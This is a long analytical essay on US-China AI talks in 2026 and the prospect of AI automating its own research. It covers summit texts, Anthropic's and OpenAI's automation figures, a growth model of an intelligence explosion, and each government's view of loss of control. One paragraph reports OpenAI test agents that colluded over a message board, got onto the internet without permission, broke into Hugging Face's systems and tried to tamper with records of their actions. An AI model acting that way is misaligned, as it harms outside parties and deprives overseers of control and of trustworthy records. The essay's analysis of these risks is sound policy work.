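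Bessent told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Bessent also said that advances in the technology would require the countries to manage new kinds of risk together. An official who later wanted to raise self-improvement could quote that statement.

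### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's travels in Asia. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports several versions of it from the interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes. In another, SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

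These would be quite different rules. The first covers every decision, even which incoming drone a ship's defences fire at, though navies already let some defensive systems choose targets automatically because a crew would be too slow. The second covers only major actions but seems to apply for as long as they last. The third applies only to the launch, so an officer could approve an operation at dawn, let an AI system pick the targets for the rest of the day and still comply. None of the three defines "involved" or "major".

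The understanding Bessent described would extend to conventional war, a considerable step beyond the Lima sentence, which covers nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in two ways. It would keep humans involved in decisions rather than in control of them, and it is known from one side's account, which Bessent gave from memory in an interview, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence in almost the same words. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

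Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the Shenzhen understanding. In the same interview he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and he defended the chip restrictions that the Commerce Department had tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. These positions are compatible, because rivals can agree on how to use a weapon while each tries to build a better one. But even in its strictest version, the understanding concerns what armed forces do with AI. Both countries could observe it fully while AI systems in their laboratories designed the next generation without human approval.

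### Did the November session take place?

It is uncertain whether the two governments held the formal AI session they had promised for November. They had not announced a date two days before the Shenzhen meeting, and no public report of a separate session appears to have followed. Bessent had said in New York that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count Shenzhen as the November exchange. The September texts would allow this, since they require only an "exchange" and do not specify who must take part. In that case, the presidents will have discussed AI again, but the specialists who would have to define an incident may not have met.

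Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of their time. The two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to the tariff truce, which they extended in September by only two months. The same economic officials handle trade and AI, so a bad quarrel over tariffs could easily delay the AI talks too. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

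### Self-improvement in the official record

Neither the Chinese list of eight outcomes nor the AI passage in the American fact sheet mentions self-improving AI. Guo's statement in May did not mention it either, and it is not among the subjects Bessent announced on 10 November. The omission in September is a little surprising, since Coxon's resignation had made the subject front-page news shortly before the summit. Neither government has said that the presidents or their staff discussed it in private.

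An American official has come close to raising uncontrolled self-improvement at least once. Anadolu Agency reported in September that Bessent said later talks might cover how to respond to grave dangers, such as "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" or private groups that acquire the means for cyber or biological attacks. Critics of self-improvement fear, among other outcomes, an AI system that people cannot control. But a protocol for responding to such an agent would take effect only after people had lost control, and a limit on self-improvement would have to apply earlier, while a company is still deciding how much of its research to hand over to AI.

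Asia Society names recursive self-improvement as a subject the two countries might take up. Its roadmap would begin with dangers both already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and the organisation expects the first arrangements to take at least one to two years. Since the roadmap dates from mid-2026, a joint measure on self-improvement would be unlikely before mid-2027 even if the talks went well.

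## How far has AI come in improving itself, and how fast could it go?

Three days after Xi's state visit ended, 22 researchers published a paper on the automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems may soon do most of the work of AI research and that progress could then speed up dramatically. Neither government had mentioned this danger in its list of outcomes from the visit. The 22 researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies much of modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers wrote in a personal capacity.

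Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they work for companies that gain when people believe their models are powerful. They think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might happen.

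### What Anthropic's 26% measures

The paper cites Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Anthropic published the 26% figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much of it AI did. A second Claude model rated the work on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. No category reached the top level, at which AI works entirely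 alone. The 26% refers to the next level down, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work counted at least as collaboration between people and AI.

An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude graded Claude's own work. Roughly two thirds of the work was classed as collaboration, the category just below leading, so a grader that was slightly too generous in deciding what counted as leading could have changed the result considerably. Even so, the index is better than a staff survey. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

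The figure also measures work rather than progress. If Claude runs the routine experiments while people decide which experiments are worth running, the quarter of the work that Claude leads may contribute much less than a quarter of the improvement in the next model. It is also unclear from the word "supervision" how closely anyone was watching. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a further look, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. Engineers presumably watch their own agents as well, but automated systems do nearly all of the other checking.

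### OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers

OpenAI released its own data on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

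Hours worked overstate what agents achieve, since an agent can spend a whole night on something useless. OpenAI also looked at whether the agents succeeded, and found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028, but admits that it has not worked out a safe route to full RSI.

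Chan and colleagues recount that over the summer, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 internal agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. So people could still stop an important step once they knew something was wrong, but stopping the research was harder. When OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the chips assigned to that class of model for research fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers switched to other models and made up about 85% of the drop.

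In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says its people use AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", and to varying degrees in technical design and coming up with research ideas. Google has given no percentage.

No Chinese developer appears to have published a comparable measure, so the only evidence is indirect and comes from how good the models are. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models (those whose developers do not let others download them) in cybersecurity in October 2026. Nobody has shown that the lag is the same for research, but if it is, Z.ai would have had tools in October like those Anthropic had in March or April, when Claude led about 1% of the work. How much research a company hands over to AI also depends on its compute and on how its engineers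 like to work, so the Chinese share could be well above or below 1%.

### Has progress sped up?

AI could do a great deal of research work without speeding up progress, for instance if it mostly ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. To find out whether this was happening at Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

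The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR very tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

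Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress has also sped up before, when AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier speed-up, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and already includes it.

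Runaway self-improvement depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it doesn't, a company could work twice as fast for years without ever working three times as fast.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. A better model then adds research capacity, because the same chips can run more copies of it or more capable ones. But discoveries also get harder, since researchers find the easy ones first. Economists express the balance between these two effects as r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI performance doubles when total research effort to date doubles once.

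One more doubling of performance therefore takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, and so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. The staff available to do this work is twice as large, because performance has just doubled. Dividing the work by the staff gives the time. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. The table shows some other cases. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in each, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long software improvements currently take to halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability.

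| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 5.4 months | 6.4 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.6 months | 2.8 months | 17 days |

If r is 0.8, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes almost two years. A fairly small change in r is enough to make performance double every few weeks instead, so it is important to measure r accurately.

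Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Ho and Whitfill, which used historical data from three subfields of AI and produced central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages behind those estimates correspond to an r of about 1.39. In the formula above, this makes each doubling take 82% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues get 76% because their model is slightly different. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Their model has a separate parameter for this, λ, and at its historical average of 1.40, twice as many researchers work 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as fast. A second parameter, β, measures how quickly discoveries get harder and averages 1.01. Dividing λ by β gives r. The difference between them, 0.39, determines the acceleration, so each doubling of performance multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.

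The famous five weeks follow from this. For the pace to increase tenfold, performance has to double about 8.5 times, which the authors round up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Progress reaches that pace at the end of the seventeen months, which begin only once AI does all the research, and that hasn't happened anywhere yet.

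A λ of 1.40 is oddly high. Large research staffs usually duplicate some of each other's work, as Chan and colleagues point out, so one would expect a value below 1. But lowering λ to 1, with the same r, delays the tenfold pace by only about six months, from 17 months to about 23.

The uncertainty in r is much more serious. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38, so the data do not rule out a loop that gradually slows down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a rough proxy at best. The data also come from years in which compute was growing fast, and some of the gains they credit to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, since most studies leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main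 training run.

The model also breaks down if it is extended indefinitely beyond nine doublings, because it then fits infinitely many doublings into about nineteen months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that equations of this kind fail at the extreme and that economists have tested them mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. The seventeen-month figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly such a loop could compound if nothing slowed it.

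### What could get in its way

The shortage of chips is probably the hardest obstacle to dismiss. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run twenty million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while today's leading companies employ thousands of people. They divide the ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces when doing a day's worth of research. But with a fixed stock of chips, twenty million researchers would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu found in 2025, using little data, that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

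But experiments may not have to grow like that. Developers already use tests on very small models to predict how a large one will behave, and better researchers might learn more from each small test. However, some methods that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale, and researchers can't be sure which ones will until they try them at large scale. Efficiency gains alone don't settle the question, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier model in the same proportion. The companies have data that could resolve this but have mostly not published it.

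A related problem is that a major training run can take three months or more. If AI advanced as much in five weeks as it now does in a year, it would make two and a half years' worth of progress during one such run, and the new model would be badly out of date when it was finished. Developers could get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, though it is unclear how far that would take them.

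Tasks that resist automation could also limit the speed-up. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth stayed at human speed, the whole would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because Claude wrote so much code that the people reviewing it became the constraint. In response, Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation can produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. That model automates research on hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports the idea of a loop driven by software alone. Chan and colleagues also concede that there is no good evidence on which tasks will resist automation longest.

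Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have disagreed about how much these bottlenecks matter. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain in staff productivity roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Staff thought its Mythos model had made them about four times as productive, which would put the required gain at about fortyfold. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about fivefold would be enough. METR's later finding supports Redwood's estimate. If overall progress really has doubled, mostly because of AI, then either Anthropic's staff now work forty times as fast, which nobody has suggested, or the required gain was much smaller than Anthropic thought. However, METR's figure comes from test scores on clearly defined tasks, and messier work may have gained less.

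Diminishing returns are the oldest objection, and r is meant to capture them. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. An AI workforce might grow fast enough to overcome this for a while, and a central estimate above 1 implies that it would. But AI cannot improve forever on a fixed stock of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1, and no one knows how much AI would improve before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) allows for loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops that fizzle out. Even a one-off but lasting threefold increase in the speed of AI research would be a serious matter for governments, because the committees, inspectors and diplomats trying to follow it would not have become any faster.

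### How much warning two governments would have

Events at Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how the warning would arrive. In August the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite and called it "plausible" that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

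Anthropic had invited METR in. A company that preferred to keep quiet could presumably stay quiet for longer, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to make such reporting compulsory. Anthropic said it made its redactions to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", who include Chinese developers. This is a problem for diplomacy, because Anthropic would be especially reluctant to share some of the details that would best warn Beijing.

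Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every three months, and suggest that AI could handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, though neither amounts to full automation. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If full automation did come in mid-2028 and the paper's model held from then on, research would reach ten times its present pace in late 2029. If r turns out to be below 1, or chips run short, the two governments could have decades, but they are unlikely to know which case they face before the loop is well under way.

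Governments negotiate much more slowly than this. If talks on self-improvement began now and moved no faster than the talks on the Lima sentence, they might produce something by 2028. Talks that began only once the acceleration was obvious to everyone would have to keep up with it. If AI had been advancing at ten times today's pace, it would have made more than three years' progress by today's standard in the four months between the Beijing summit and the officials' first meeting on AI.

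## Does either government treat self-improvement as a danger?

Talks on self-improvement could begin early enough only if at least one government took the danger seriously before the acceleration was obvious to everyone. So far, neither government appears to have adopted a policy that names recursive self-improvement as a danger. But senior people in both capitals have spoken about AI escaping human control, and China's regulators have acknowledged the possibility in writing.

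How well a statement shows a government's position depends on who made it. An American president can commit the government in one sentence and withdraw the commitment a week later. A regulator's framework takes longer to write and to abandon. Statements in Chinese newspapers need especially careful reading, because the Communist Party controls the papers but lets scholars publish views in them that no ministry has endorsed. Each government's actions are also useful evidence.

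### Trump on guardrails

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November his tone had changed. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he also told them "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

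In two months Trump went from denying the danger to conceding that there was something to manage, but he still insisted that nothing should make the United States lose its lead. AI that speeds up AI research is one of the main ways to keep a lead, so a limit on self-improvement would be among the guardrails that most threaten it. A joint limit might be easier for him to accept, because if it held back Chinese companies equally, the gap between the two countries could stay the same.

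However, none of these remarks mentions AI building AI. Trump has also not explained how a guardrail differs from robust regulation, though he may have meant that companies should adopt safeguards voluntarily. "Too super" is even harder to interpret, because less than two months earlier he had ordered the executive branch to call ordinary AI "super intelligence".

On 4 October Trump also announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). An intelligence chief is well placed to find out what Chinese laboratories are doing but has no obvious authority to tell an American company how to run its research. The choice suggests the White House thinks of dangerous AI mainly as something foreigners might build or steal.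 Clayton could still ask American companies what they are seeing in their own laboratories, and some would probably answer.

### The lead as protection

The administration's most consistent position is that the best protection against dangerous AI is for the United States to stay ahead. Bessent said so in May and again in November, and no senior official seems to have contradicted him. The reasoning is that the leading country gets each new ability first, so it can study it and prepare defences before anyone else has it. It can also negotiate from strength. And if something like an intelligence explosion is coming anyway, an American official would prefer it to start in the United States rather than in China.

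All of this concerns the danger that a rival gets there first. A lead doesn't by itself protect against a loop that the leading company's own staff can no longer follow, and wanting to keep the lead is a reason to hand more of the research over to AI. A lead would help if the company used the extra time for safety, as an official might argue, but a company with three American competitors a few weeks behind it may have very little extra time, however far behind the Chinese are.

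RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, has tried to identify when a lead is worth relying on. Its paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, describes seven possible American strategies. They range from dominance, in which the United States leads and suppresses others, to a verifiable global moratorium above set thresholds. In one, the United States would lead a consortium, including China, to build superintelligence with pooled compute and shared governance. Another, "acceleration", relies on competing companies to make AI safe while making it useful.

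RAND doesn't pick any of the seven strategies, because the right choice depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how close the danger is, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether countries can restrain themselves together. If the danger is close, RAND favours strategies that buy time. Meanwhile, it recommends that Washington spend money to keep its options open, including on tools to see what AI developers are doing at home and abroad and technology to verify a possible agreement.

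Clark thinks current American strategy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He co-founded Anthropic, which has called for stricter rules, so he is hardly neutral. The comparison fits Trump's opposition to robust regulation fairly well, but it fits Bessent's plans less well, because comparing safety tests with China and setting up a line for incident warnings would at least be a start on safety.

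### What Washington has done, and who dissents

An executive order by Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their large training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order would not have measured how much of the research AI was doing, but it gave officials a way to ask developers about it.

Export controls are probably the American policy that most slows self-improvement, because self-improvement needs compute. But they slow it only in China, and their purpose is to preserve the American advantage. Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes each agency's priorities in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies think most about unlikely disasters, but they focus on whether a technology would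 help China's armed forces. The Treasury watches capital, the Commerce Department weighs security against sales, and the State Department considers whether allies will follow. In Cai's account, no department is responsible for asking whether an American company is losing control of its own research.

According to Cai, Republicans worry that early regulation would let China win the AI race, while Democrats worry about jobs, discrimination, copyright and the power of large companies, and fear that a public backlash would eventually hurt American competitiveness. Neither party's concerns, as Cai describes them, include loss of control, so the members of Congress who do talk about it are somewhat unusual. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine opposed to the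 bill, reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Casar's proposal is the clearest statement by any American official that self-improvement itself should be stopped. But it commits nobody else, because a bill must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, and this president opposes robust regulation. Some pressure also comes from inside the industry, where more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the government for rules to slow AI development, according to a New York Times report that Cowhig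 (2026) reproduces in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Many of the signers presumably know how much of that development AI already does.

### What Beijing has put in writing

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in more detail than the White House has. In September 2024, a safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, warned that AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, traces how the wording developed. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and adopts "trusted application, preventing loss of control"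 as a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

This leap is probably the closest thing in Chinese policy to an intelligence explosion, but the framework does not specify what would cause it. A laboratory might get a leap from AI systems that redesign their successors, from a much bigger training run, or from one very good human idea. An engineer could read the passage, understand that Beijing feared the result, and still go ahead with research that might cause it. The framework is also guidance. It describes risks and recommends precautions, but does not forbid companies to let AI direct their research.

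Xi put the same concern more briefly, and with far more authority, on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for keeping AI always under human control. Officials and Party writers have repeated the passage ever since. He also said that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary that a Party website published two days later, interprets the image to mean that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless, which leaves little room for a halt. Its examples of what can go wrong are biased algorithms, people trapped in a narrow range of information, and the misuse of data. It does not connect "controllable" with machines seeking power.

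In May 2026, Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. In a laboratory where agents do the research, the users are the company's own engineers, so this rule could in principle apply to self-improvement. But its drafters may well have been thinking of agents that move money or book travel. It is also unclear whether an engineer who approves a long list of changes without reading it has had the final say.

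Meng Fanzhe (2026) reports in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, a commentary in the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, that Chinese authorities have commissioned a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications. The word "applications" suggests that the standard will cover products in use, so it would probably not cover recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory. China is also working on a broader AI law, as the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo told a UN meeting in August. It has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies, but its standards do let developers hire outside assessors.

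China's international work on AI has produced more institutions than limits. Its Global AI Governance Initiative calls for pursuing development and safety together, and in 2026 China set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Over the next five years, China plans to offer 5,000 training places to people from developing countries and to bring its weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries. These offers are useful and help explain why many governments like the Chinese programme. But they concern who shares in AI and who has a voice in the rules, and a country could accept all of them without limiting how fast its companies automate their research.

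### Two meanings of control

Beijing's statements about human control also have a domestic political meaning that Washington's lack. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six main risks in the essay, including a threat to the security of China's political system. Chen also warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger the networks that China's essential services depend on. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue system does. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise sees China's race for AI as inseparable from the need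 to preserve the Party's control.

It isn't clear what this implies for self-improvement. The Chinese Communist Party insists on supervising what chatbots may say about its history, so it should dislike a system whose workings nobody can supervise. That would give China a stronger motive than the United States to forbid an uncontrolled loop. But the Party might also accept a loop whose products stay politically obedient, even if no engineer understood how they had become so capable. Censors can check a model's answers about Taiwan in an afternoon, but they can't check its aims the same way.

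Beijing does not want to slow AI development, whatever it fears. In September the Party newspaper Global Times reported the Anthropic researchers' warning that AI could destroy humanity, then attacked Anthropic's call for a slower pace as a Cold War tactic. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, explains that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The Party had its own reasons for speed before Anthropic's call. In May Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy that advises on technology policy, reminded officials in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for the country.

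### Scholars who go further

Some Chinese scholars publicly raise concerns that the government does not. Zeng Yi, who directs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, discussed superintelligence, in the older sense, with a commentator at *People's Daily*, which published the interview on 9 January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). He said that today's method of instilling human values, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, would probably fail on a superintelligent system. He also warned against an arms race and called for an effective international institution to coordinate safety. In China Daily's English excerpts, *Superintelligence development* (2026), he concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation.

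That directly contradicts the claim that calls for a slowdown are a trick, although Zeng said it eight months before Chinese media used that claim against Anthropic. He went further in July at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said that the risk of AI replacing humans and leading to their extinction has always existed, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it.

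The January interview was still an expert's opinion, and China Daily printed a notice that the views were not necessarily its own. The English and Chinese versions also differ on who has the greater duty to prevent reckless development. In English, Zeng places it on "countries with advanced AI technologies", which plainly include China. The Chinese text, as 人民日报 (2026) printed it, places the duty on states in general but especially on "developed countries" that have mastered advanced technology. China officially calls itself a developing country, and the interviewer had just complained that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. A Chinese reader could therefore take the passage as advice to the Americans, which perhaps made it easier to publish.

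Such work can also appear at official events. On the day Xi spoke in Shanghai, a research centre at Fudan released a study of superintelligence at the same conference. The centre announced the study in CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). The Party evidently tolerates the subject and may find it useful to have experts who know it. But allowing a university to release a report does not make its findings a position that Chinese negotiators will defend.

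### One sentence in Qiushi

The hardest text to classify appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the problems of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that advanced autonomous agents already show signs of continuing self-evolution, so conventional tests can't predict the limits of what they will be able to do. Qing adds that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

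Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. It can reasonably be read as a policy signal. *Qiushi* exists to explain the leadership's thinking to Party members, so its editors are unlikely to have mentioned a threat to human survival by accident, especially in the week of a summit. The idea had also appeared in earlier official documents. The 2025 framework referred to a leap in intelligence, and the commentary on it mentioned human survival. On 27 November, the journal's website repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

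Part of the case for reading it as the journal's own opinion comes from the rest of the article. The alarming sentence follows longer passages on forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries, the fragmentation of global rules and the harm done by "certain countries" that repeatedly impose export controls. Qing argues that these controls have damaged the trust needed for joint risk assessment, but does not call for slowing down. A sceptic could say that Qing uses the danger mainly to support Beijing's existing goals of a bigger role for the UN and fewer restrictions on chips.

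The byline is little help in telling whose views the article expresses. Qing Yuan may be a pen name, like Wen Ping, the name on a July article about AI in the same journal, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism. A pen name can mean that the article states an institution's position or that a staff writer was assigned to write it.

The translation is also uncertain. The phrase is 智能爆发, which jacquesthibs notes some Chinese readers take more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion in the technical sense is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. 爆发 is used for volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of disease. On the looser reading, Qing was only describing a period of very rapid progress. The sentence on self-evolving agents earlier in the article makes the technical reading more likely, but not certain.

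The Party's publications since then weigh against a change of policy. On 1 December, *People's Daily* carried *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an article on safe and controllable AI by the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang quotes Xi on human control, lists loss of control among the risks, and proposes a list of forbidden practices to mark the red lines. The article mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor a threat to survival. When Chinese leaders decide on a new formula, officials usually start repeating it, but this one has not yet appeared outside the journal that printed it. Still, one article two weeks later is weak evidence, and a provincial academic may not be among the first to hear of a change.

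The most likely explanation, which falls between the two readings, is that someone with authority over *Qiushi* thought Party members should know about the danger, or at least did not object to their reading about it. A Chinese official can now raise the subject more easily because there is a Party text to cite, but that text contains no guidance on what to propose.

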